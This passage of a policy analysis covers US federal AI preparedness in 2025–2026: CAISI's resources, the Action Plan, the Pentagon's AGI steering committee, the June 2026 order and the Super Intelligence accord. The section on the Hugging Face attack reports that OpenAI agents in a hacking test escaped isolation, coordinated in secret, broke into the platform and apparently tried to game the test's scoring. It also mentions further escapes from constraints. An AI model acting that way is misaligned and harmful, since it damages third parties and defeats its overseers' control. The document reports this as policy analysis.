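Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) describes a turn from long-term risk mitigation to speed and competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, by MacKenzie at Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the core mission as continuing under a new name. The list of tasks mostly supports MacKenzie's view. Carvao's concern would matter more if a test produced a bad result, because the same small staff now has to both promote American AI and find fault with it.

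CAISI had 20 to 30 full-time employees by March 2026, according to the America First Policy Institute. The institute's summary lists fifteen tasks that the administration's July 2025 action plan gave CAISI, in addition to Lutnick's six. That is nearly one task per employee, although some tasks overlap.

CAISI's budget was also small. Congress provided up to 10 million dollars for the 2026 fiscal year but did not guarantee the full amount, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, also counts part of a loan from a federal technology fund and puts the year's total at about 15 million. It estimates that even a limited version of CAISI, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, needs 26 million a year. The America First Policy Institute wants 50 to 100 million.

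Meanwhile, the administration had asked Congress to cut the budget of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, by $325 million, MeriTalk reported. Congress raised it instead. The request covered NIST as a whole, so it does not prove that anyone wanted a weaker CAISI. In January 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026).

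### What officials said about AGI

Officials explained their approach mostly in terms of competition. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the White House, repeats his words and compares AI to the space race. Kratsios told Congress the same month that he wanted American AI to become "a default AI of the world", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

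Two of the president's advisers on AI doubted that AGI was close. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks wrote on X that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. He pointed out that the leading companies' models performed about equally well, whereas the pessimists had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others behind. Sriram Krishnan said the idea of imminent AGI was a harmful distraction and that events had disproved it. Sacks's evidence counts against a single company pulling far ahead, but it provides little information about when the leading companies might reach AGI, since they could all advance quickly at a similar pace.

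Vance was less dismissive. He told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve rapidly and may escape human control within a few years. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of hand, and Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not pause. This is Mitre's conflict between the risks of losing control and losing the lead.

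The action plan, which Sacks signed with Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, does not mention AGI. It does acknowledge that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and it includes a promise to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks". Senator Rounds did use the term AGI in Congress, where he introduced his bill on military planning for it in the same month.

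### Preparation for more capable systems in the AI Action Plan

The plan recommends actions for federal agencies but includes no budget or dates. Kratsios expected agencies to carry them out within six to twelve months, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Roughly eight of the plan's thirty headings concern the testing, security or failure of AI systems, or the misuse of biology.

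America's AI Action Plan puts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in charge of testing American frontier models, together with their developers, for risks such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. CAISI must also examine foreign systems used in American infrastructure. The argument for testing American models is that American companies are ahead, so dangerous abilities in their models show what foreign adversaries will soon have. An official who thinks AGI is decades away can accept this reasoning, which makes the testing more likely to last. But developers still choose whether to take part, and the plan does not specify a result that would lead the government to request a delay.

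**Incident response.** Under the plan, agencies would prepare for failures of AI systems that could interrupt essential services. NIST would work with industry on standards and equipment for response teams, including portable kits. The agency that defends civilian networks would revise its playbooks so that security officers consult CAISI and their own department's AI chief. A new centre led by the Department of Homeland Security would pass warnings about AI threats to companies that run power, water and other infrastructure.

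Joe O'Brien, a researcher at IAPS, a think tank that works on the security of advanced AI, welcomed these provisions, which are more practical than anything in the public part of Biden's memorandum. But they add AI to plans for ordinary cyber incidents, such as an intruder tampering with a power company's AI system. Those plans would be less useful if a developer lost control of a model, because responders would then need to know which data centres were running copies and who could order them to stop.

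**Interpretability and control.** The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The White House proposed a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against inputs designed to mislead a system. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, would lead it with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The stated aim was to let the armed forces use AI where lives are at stake, but people worried about losing control of AI would want much the same research. The Institute for Law & AI expected each of the three proposed actions to be useful for the security of frontier AI. How useful they are will depend on their funding, for which the plan gives no figure.

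The administration also proposed several smaller measures. Every institution that receives federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises. The most sensitive AI data centres would have to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. The Pentagon would sign agreements giving it priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency. These agreements are genuine contingency planning, although the administration had a war in mind rather than an accident with AI.

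### Adoption and competition in the plan

Most of the remaining headings concern building AI faster, using it more and selling it abroad. The plan recommends quicker permits for data centres, exports of complete American AI systems to allies, tighter controls on chip-making equipment, and less federal money for states with burdensome AI rules. It also proposes retraining for workers. NIST would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks, although, as CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes, that guidance does not specifically mention misinformation.

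Every government employee whose work could benefit from a frontier language model would get access to one and training in how to use it. The Pentagon would list tasks to automate and, once AI could do a task, try to hand it over permanently and as quickly as practicable.

Adopting AI can help a government prepare for more capable systems. Officials who use frontier models every day will notice new abilities sooner than officials who read about them, and adoption is also how a government would deal with Mitre's systemic shifts. Permanent automation is riskier, because a department that moves or dismisses the people who used to do a job has nobody to take over when the model fails or a rival finds a way to deceive it.

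### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy (2025), which runs the programme, wants American researchers and engineers to be twice as productive, and their work to have twice the impact, within ten years. The result will be hard to check, because there is no agreed measure of scientific productivity or impact.

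The order names six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*, Kratsios provides general leadership and Energy Secretary Chris Wright carries out the work. Wright's department must build an "American Science and Security Platform" that links the national laboratories' supercomputers and other computing resources. The platform will also draw on the government's scientific datasets, many of which private developers do not have.

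A model trained on such data would suggest a material or an experiment, a laboratory would test it, and the results would improve the next suggestion. Testing is likely to be the slow step. The action plan had already warned that predictions are of little use unless scientists can run more experiments, and proposed automated laboratories for that reason.

McKenzie (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics that members of the administration compared the Genesis Mission in scale to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The comparison can mislead, because the China commission had used the name "Manhattan Project" for a project to build AGI before China. Genesis applies AI to chosen scientific fields, and AGI is not its stated goal.

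The Genesis Mission could still affect readiness in two ways. The Energy Department is building large data centres for it, and its staff will gain experience of running big models on the government's own machines. The mission also tries to automate parts of research, one of the abilities that participants in the Capitol forum wanted to treat as a warning sign. If the mission succeeds, that warning sign may appear in the government's own laboratories, so it would make sense for CAISI to test the mission's systems as it tests those of private companies.

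### Hiring experts and using AI inside government

The federal government pays AI experts much less than leading AI companies do. Non-executive federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earned more than $500,000, according to figures collected by the America First Policy Institute. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Agencies can already legally skip many of the usual hiring steps for AI specialists, but faster hiring does not make the jobs more attractive.

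The administration's main response was the US Tech Force, which it announced in December 2025. It places cohorts of 1,000 fellows in agencies for one or two years, under managers from the private sector. About 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. Such short terms suit software projects better than testing bodies, where examiners need time to learn how to find models' hidden weaknesses.

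The institute proposed several additions:

- **Salary support.** Congress would give the programme 50 million dollars to cover a third of each fellow's pay. Spread over 1,000 fellows, that implies salaries of about 150,000 dollars.
- **A part-time reserve.** Experts could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies, starting with a 100-million-dollar Pentagon scheme.
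- **A special hiring power.** Agency heads could each appoint up to 20 AI experts outside the normal rules on recruitment and pay.

The reserve would probably bring in people the government could not otherwise afford. It would also open sensitive work to people whose employers sell models to the government or submit them for testing, so it would need strict rules on conflicts of interest. In June 2026 the White House adopted a related idea, giving officials 120 days to begin setting up a national security reserve of AI specialists from outside government.

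Buying AI can be as difficult as hiring for it. The America First Policy Institute blames a rule that divides Pentagon money into research, procurement and maintenance. Modern software suppliers do all three at once, so the institute wants a single category for AI. Computers cleared for secret work are also scarce. In 2025 the military command responsible for the Middle East acquired 28 advanced Nvidia chips, and its chief data officer said he knew of no other classified Pentagon network with as much computing power. Commercial data centres built that year often had tens of thousands of such chips. The institute recommends building secure facilities with the equivalent of at least 100,000, perhaps within 18 months.

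In *The AI Adoption Gap*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) explains why slow government adoption of AI could become dangerous. If AI companies and their customers work much faster than regulators, officials will struggle to understand what is happening, let alone respond. The gap in capability can also grow even if the government's delay stays constant. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and the government is always two years behind. When the frontier is at 4 units, the government is at 1, a gap of 3. Two years later, the frontier is at 16 and the government at 4, a gap of 12.

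The Foundation for American Innovation warned that AI lawyers could swamp the courts with lawsuits, and that AI-written comments could overwhelm agencies that must consider public responses before making a rule. Very large volumes of lawful use would be enough to cause either problem. The foundation therefore wanted every federal agency to review its own readiness for a world with AGI.

Vaintrob also warns that a government that puts off adoption may rush into it after a crisis, when the systems are more powerful and there is less time to test them. The report recommends steady adoption now, simple safeguards that agencies will still follow under pressure, and emergency teams of experts whom the government could borrow. These proposals are more useful than a general instruction to speed up or slow down, but the evidence that government is behind is rather indirect. It includes surveys of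 public employees and job advertisements, which were four times as likely to involve AI in the private sector as in government. Neither measures how well an agency would cope in an emergency.

### Did the change weaken readiness?

The argument that the change weakened the government's preparations rests mainly on its access to information. The government gave up its legal claim to developers' test results and relied on companies to share them voluntarily. It gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had a staff of a few dozen, a much longer list of duties and told it to focus on demonstrable risks. A company that objected to CAISI's questions could end its agreement, and officials might then learn about a dangerous model from news reports.

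The administration responds that losing the race is the greater danger. In the action plan, the White House objected that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and argued that the government must remove obstacles for private companies while staying "at the forefront" of evaluating their models. The administration's supporters can also point to measures that Biden's documents lacked, such as the incident playbooks and the Pentagon's emergency claim on computing power.

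This is a reasonable defence of the plan as a whole but a weak defence of ending the reports. Biden's order never required companies to get permission before releasing a model, and the White House objected to what the order might lead to. The administration could have kept a narrow reporting duty and ruled out licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's proposal shows that such a duty could be compatible with a strongly pro-industry policy.

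Trump's approach also shared a weakness with Biden's, since it relied on what *How the White House's Action Plan Aims to Build AI Leadership* calls actions the executive branch can take on its own. In March 2026, the America First Policy Institute urged Congress to write CAISI into law because a future president could otherwise abolish the centre without asking Congress.

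## The Pentagon committee on artificial general intelligence

Congress has written one piece of AGI planning into law. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026 required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The NDAA sets policy for the armed forces, and because Congress passes one every year, members attach proposals to it that might not otherwise get a vote. The law puts some of the most senior people in the Pentagon on the committee but provides no staff or money for it. By the middle of 2026, there was no public sign that the committee existed.

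### From the Rounds bill to Section 1535

The provision began as S. 2604, which Senator Rounds introduced on 31 July 2025. The bill proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with five duties, all related to AGI.

The House started from a much longer text by John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican. His proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025), would have put a single Pentagon office in charge of a ten-year initiative on advanced AI. The office would have held war games and written plans for responding to crises, including those caused by AI that people could no longer control. It would also have checked how well American developers protected their models from theft, looked for ways to detect and disrupt Chinese projects, and assessed the idea of a secret Pentagon-led project to build advanced AI. The House passed its defence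 bill on 10 September 2025 with a section of the same title, according to Bill Sponsor's *Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery and National Defense Authorization Act* (2025).

Negotiators from the two chambers published a compromise in December, which became law on the 18th. It kept Rounds's committee under a new name.

| | Rounds's bill | Moolenaar's amendment | Section 1535 |
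|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Steering committee | Initiative run by one office | Steering committee |
| Subject | AGI | AGI and other systems at the frontier | Systems beyond any existing ones, including AGI |
| Definition of AGI | Potential to match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks | None | None |
| Crisis planning | None | War games and response plans | None |
| Meetings | No minimum | Not applicable | At least every three months |
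| Reports to Congress | One, by 31 January 2027 | After 90 days, then every 180 days | One, by 31 January 2027 |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027 | Ten years after enactment | 31 December 2027 |

*Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the final text as a mixture of the House and Senate versions. ARI says it helped shape both, so it knows the drafting well but has a reason to present the result as a success. Most of the structure came from Rounds. The House's influence is easier to see in the wider subject and the new attention to managing risk.

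The committee's duties changed along with its name. The law added a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, such as AGI. Two of its six duties, on the effects of AI inside the Pentagon and on a strategy for adopting it, refer to "advanced or general purpose" AI and do not mention AGI. An ordinary chatbot is general-purpose, so the committee could carry out both duties by studying software that Pentagon staff already use. The negotiators also dropped Rounds's ideas for financing adoption and added a requirement to consider how people could override AI.

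The law does not define AGI, and it does not say which date determines whether a system is "existing". Developers release new frontier models several times a year, so by the time the report is due, a policy for systems more advanced than those of December 2025 might describe systems the Pentagon has already bought.

The loss of Moolenaar's crisis planning matters more than the missing definition. The law requires the committee to prepare for an adversary's use of AI, but not to plan for an emergency caused by an American model. The committee's six duties also leave out one of the five problems RAND lists, the danger that the race itself might start a war.

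### The members and their duties

AGORA's copy of the law lists thirteen members by office. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. The other members are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau; the under secretaries for buying equipment, research, intelligence and the budget; and the department's chief digital and AI officer. The Secretary can add others from the department and from "innovation centers", but the law reserves no seat for an AI company, the Department of Energy or CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body.

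The committee's forecasts must cover the technologies that could lead to AGI "across multiple time horizons". These include frontier models, AI agents, new chip designs, neuromorphic computing (hardware loosely modelled on the brain) and the infrastructure for using AI on a large scale. Such forecasts affect what the armed forces buy. A ship ordered today may serve for decades, and a navy that expects software to do most of the crew's work in ten years should order a different ship. Using several time horizons is sensible because experts disagree so much about dates. But the law does not require probabilities, so the committee could describe every technology on the list without saying when it expects any of them to matter.

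Assessing rivals means studying their technology, operations and military doctrine, as well as any attempt to build AGI. If adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it, as Mitre suggested, analysts would have to follow military exercises and training manuals as well as the test scores of the best Chinese models.

The committee must also develop options for defending against hostile AI, which the law calls "counter-artificial intelligence strategies". The law gives no examples, but defending against automated cyberattacks would be an obvious one, and feeding false data to an enemy's targeting system would be another. The second kind of work is likely to go in a classified annex, which the law allows.

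The adoption strategy has to set out ethical, policy and technical limits that keep "appropriate human decision making" in the use of AI, though only "to the extent practical". It also has to assess whether commanders could still oversee their operations and override the software. An override is of little use to someone who doesn't have time to use it. If a system recommends 200 targets in an hour, an officer has 18 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. The words "to the extent practical" would let the department decide that closer control is impossible in such cases, where it matters most.

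The Pentagon already has a directive on autonomous weapons, which requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, reports that Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the department 90 days to update this directive. That deadline fell in early September, almost five months before the committee's report is due. The department may therefore settle its main rules on human control before the committee gives any advice. The under secretary for policy, who normally must approve new autonomous weapons, is also not among the committee's thirteen named members, though the Secretary could add that office.

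### No public sign of the committee

Basumallik and colleagues found that, as of 30 June 2026, no public materials showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee by the deadline or held a first meeting. No announcement, list of members or publication appears to have followed. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, since the law does not require it to tell Congress or the public that it has set up the committee or that the committee has met.

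The law at least specifies who should attend. Emil Michael has a seat as under secretary for research and engineering, and in October 2026 he became a leader of the president's Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Cameron Stanley has a seat as the department's AI chief. In MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, Stanley rejects calls to slow AI development, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". He was speaking at a public event in September, not for the committee, but the remark gives some idea of how at least one member would approach its work.

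Senator Jim Banks of Indiana tried to influence the committee before it was due to exist. In a letter of 3 March (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026), he asked for a staff briefing within 60 days and suggested six subjects, nearly all about China. He asked how well the Pentagon could predict the abilities of Chinese models before their release, and whether power use, cooling or chip shipments would reveal a secret data centre. He also asked whether recursive self-improvement could give one country a lasting lead. The committee does not have to answer his questions, several of which cover subjects from Moolenaar's amendment that the negotiators had left out.

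The first thing the law requires anyone to publish is the unclassified part of the report due on 31 January 2027.

### The team that assesses models already in use

Congress required a separate team for AI that the Pentagon already has or is about to buy. Under AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the Secretary had to establish the team by 1 June 2026, with the AI chief as its leader and members from across the department. The team has until June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing models, including performance standards, test procedures and security requirements. The department then has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. The framework must let the department use other agencies' assessments, so CAISI's tests could save the team some work.

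This team is more secure than the steering committee. It lasts until the end of 2030, when another part of the department takes over its duties, and the Secretary must brief Congress within 30 days of each main step. But its timetable is slow for a field in which the leading models change several times a year.

The definition of a major system creates another problem because it covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those the department uses solely for research, development or testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users. An experimental model with 40 users could be the most capable one in the Pentagon and still be exempt from the required assessment.

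The steering committee could look at such a model, because its remit covers advanced systems of any size. But the law does not require the two bodies to work together. The committee also expires on 31 December 2027, the day before the assessments are due, so it will see the results only if the department finishes early.

### The 2026 proposal for an AGI Preparedness Initiative

In June 2026 Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a more permanent arrangement for the fiscal 2027 bill. His text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have created an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the AI chief, with no expiry date. In March, With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) had already listed a proposal to make threats from AGI part of that official's job.

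The amendment restored much of what Congress had dropped from Moolenaar's version. The AI chief would run war games, write plans for working with developers and data-centre owners in a crisis, and identify any legal powers the department lacked. Harrigan also added several new requirements:

- The AI chief would define tiers of AGI, according to what systems could do in fields such as cyberattack and weapons research.
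- A dedicated group of analysts would follow Chinese progress and produce a classified assessment at least once a year.
- At least half of the technical staff would need graduate education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field, and staff could spend 90 days or more at leading AI companies and laboratories.
- Every general and admiral would take a course on AI, including the problem of controlling it.
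- Within a year, the AI chief would have a plan for putting the findings into the armed forces' contingency plans.

The tiers would have improved on Section 1535 because officials could attach a different response to each one. The amendment defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, but the tiers would have let the department prepare for a model that was dangerous at hacking without meeting that definition. Like the 2025 law, the amendment provided no money of its own, although it would have given the AI chief special authority to hire experts.

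It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities among the bill's technology provisions but does not mention an AGI initiative, though a short news report could easily have left it out. The House passed the bill narrowly on 22 July 2026. Eight days earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on their chamber's version, partly because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In about mid-November, Senator Tim Kaine still expected the defence bill and the year's military spending to "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). Even if the House did adopt the initiative, it would have to remain in the bill through negotiations over the final text.

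### What a committee without money or power can achieve

The steering committee cannot regulate a company or give orders to another agency, and it must draw any staff from elsewhere in the department. Time may be its scarcest resource. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Four two-hour meetings would allow 80 minutes for each of its six duties. Subordinates will therefore do most of the work, and they usually lack the authority to settle a dispute between, say, the Air Force and the budget office. The report will probably satisfy Congress but leave the hardest questions for later.

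The committee's main advantage is that its members have power in their other jobs. The comptroller oversees the budget, the acquisition chief oversees purchasing, and the Deputy Secretary approves exceptions to the autonomous weapons policy. If they agree on a rule, they can carry it out without giving the committee any powers. They could also write safety conditions into contracts with AI developers, which would bind companies that want the Pentagon's business. Basumallik and colleagues note that the department has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems.

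The committee could influence large decisions. The administration asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Advice that improved the use of 1 percent of that sum would affect $460 million. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would also have the Pentagon prepare for AI agents across the department and allow a separate military command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. A senior official ought to consider what happens to both plans if the software becomes far more capable.

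The department's leaders may be more interested in speed. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth, to whom the steering committee answers, tells staff to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how closely a system follows its developers' intentions). The strategy also creates a board to remove whatever slows adoption. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) points out that this attitude might make the Section 1533 assessments less cautious than the law's wording suggests.

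The January report should arrive in time for the fiscal 2028 defence bill, and the committee then has eleven months left with nothing further to deliver. Basumallik and colleagues recommend that Congress send letters, hold hearings and request briefings to make sure the committee uses that time. They argue that putting the findings into practice could matter far more than writing the report. That seems right, provided the report assigns tasks to named officials. A report that only surveyed promising technologies would meet the legal requirement but leave the Pentagon about as prepared as it was before.

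## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration spent its first year removing duties from AI companies. In 2026 it began asking them for early access to their models and for promises about how they would control those models. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release. On 29 September he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls and outside audits. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, and the Justice Department set up its own task force that month. None of these measures lets the government stop a company from releasing a model.

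### The June order

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, opens by defending deregulation. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), credits the administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers. It then acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", and nearly all of the rest concerns hacking. That focus probably made the order easier for the administration to accept, because officials did not have to believe that AGI was near. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had told federal testers to concentrate on demonstrable risks, and testers can demonstrate that a model finds flaws in software.

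Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". These tests can identify a dangerous model that was trained with too little computing power to meet Biden's threshold. But because they are classified, outsiders cannot check where the new threshold is. The definition is also based only on hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

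A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition. If the model does, the developer can give federal examiners access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The Treasury, the NSA and the agency that defends civilian networks lead this work, and had until 1 August to design the framework. They need only consult the Commerce Department, although its testing body, CAISI, already had agreements with developers and experience examining their models.

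The order's defensive measures had earlier deadlines. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 July as the deadline for the 30-day tasks. By then the Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute repairs. If fifty organisations scan the same program with the same model, they will find many of the same flaws, and somebody has to decide which to repair first and keep the details secret until a repair exists. The order also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This partly addresses a problem with restricted releases, which can shut out defenders as well as attackers.

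### Limits on releasing models

The June order gave the administration no legal basis for delaying or restricting a release. It expressly rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence, permit or "preclearance" for new models. Any delay requires the developer's agreement. Suppose a company plans to release a model to its partners on 1 September and gives federal examiners access on 2 August. If the examiners find that the model can break into hospital networks, they can warn the company and help speed up repairs, but they cannot postpone the release.

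Anthropic had already chosen to restrict access to Mythos, one of its most capable models. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the order that only a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, could use Mythos, and that Anthropic had just added another 150 organisations. The federal framework is much like this arrangement, except that the government gets access first and advises on who gets it next. The order does not define a trusted partner, so it is unclear whether an allied government could be one.

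Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order as an important step. They had good reason to, since it offered them a federal assessment of their models and left the final decision to them. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed the policy, with some criticism.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In mid-July, before the framework was due, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking abilities and were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised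 board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Nobody outside the company was using the agents as a released product, so a scheme tied to release dates would have been little help. The June order had told prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers illegally. It is less clear how a prosecutor would treat a company whose agents broke in without anyone telling them to, as happened in this attack.

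OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints in further incidents. According to *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, these incidents strengthened existing fears about AI in Washington, where voters were pressing lawmakers to curb or slow its development. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. By late September the administration had both a security problem and a political one, which the accord addressed without a new law.

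### The accord, commitment by commitment

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord with Trump at the White House. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out its four layers of control. The companies had no deadlines until 3 December, when they discussed the accord with members of the Force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines the White House announced afterwards, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI.

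| Commitment | What each company promised in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
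| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent body assess the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive reports on it | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January |

The promise on internal controls responds most directly to the July attack. It applies during training as well as after release, so it covers unreleased models. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what to monitor. It does not specify what a company must do, such as stopping a training run, if monitoring finds something alarming. The minimum standards due in January could settle this, but they are "internal standards", and the White House has not announced a text that all six companies must use.

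The internal team checks the people who run the controls. It can be useful if it can report bad news without going through the executives who want to release the model. The accord allows for this by having the teams operating the controls, and the auditors, report to the board committee. How well this works will depend on whether the internal team has access to unreleased models and whether its members can be dismissed for being inconvenient. The accord covers neither.

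Hiring an outside auditor is the largest change for companies that have mostly assessed their own models. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Six companies could hire six auditors with six different tests, and nobody could compare the results. A company that chooses its own auditor may also prefer a lenient one. Financial auditing has a similar conflict of interest, which governments try to limit with legal standards and penalties for auditors who break them.

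The auditor's task is also narrow. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), auditors assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". A detection system can work as designed and still miss a new kind of attack. An auditor could approve such a system without deciding whether the model was safe to release.

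The deadline for the board committee is the least firm, because the White House used the word "aim" only for this item. An auditor hired on the last day of December would have a month to examine the company's controls before the committee met. The first review of compliance will probably rely heavily on what the company's staff tell the directors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. None of the four commitments requires them to publish an audit or send it to the government. The accord states that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so anyone who wants a law could start from a text that the main companies have already accepted.

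At the December meeting, the officials and companies also discussed cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. They repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". By then, the Force was helping to inform the public about how serious the threat was, as well as preparing policy recommendations.

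### Executive Order 14434 and the official name for AI

On the same day as the accord, Trump signed the order that renamed AI. The order, published in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts, grants or earlier presidential orders. Laws keep the old term because a president cannot amend them.

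The official reason for the name change is that today's systems do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence. Trump gave a simpler reason in a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, arguing that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The Hindustan Times attributes the change to public hostility over electricity prices and jobs, and the poll figures make that explanation plausible.

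The new official name complicates planning for advanced AI because it applies even to spam filters but is almost identical to the researchers' term "superintelligence". An official who reads that an agency has "a plan for SI" cannot tell which systems the plan covers. Agencies will need other terms for the most powerful models, and they can already use the June order's "covered frontier model".

Kratsios had to propose the legal definition by 28 November and recommend any related changes to existing statutes. The definition must reflect the abilities of the newest systems. This is difficult because a definition that covers only those systems would leave agencies with no approved word for the ordinary software they now have to call "SI", while one that covers all AI would only change the name in the law.

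Read literally, the order calls for CAISI to be renamed a second time, because its full name includes "AI". The exception for statutory language would do little to prevent this, since no law fixes the centre's name. Renaming the centre would not change its duties or give it more staff, but developers and foreign partners would have to get used to the office's third name since 2023.

Trump has tried to extend the term beyond the government. In late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, would soon make it mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, explains that the SEC could issue guidance or question companies about the words in their filings. A binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies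 could challenge it in court as compelled speech.

### The Super Intelligence Force

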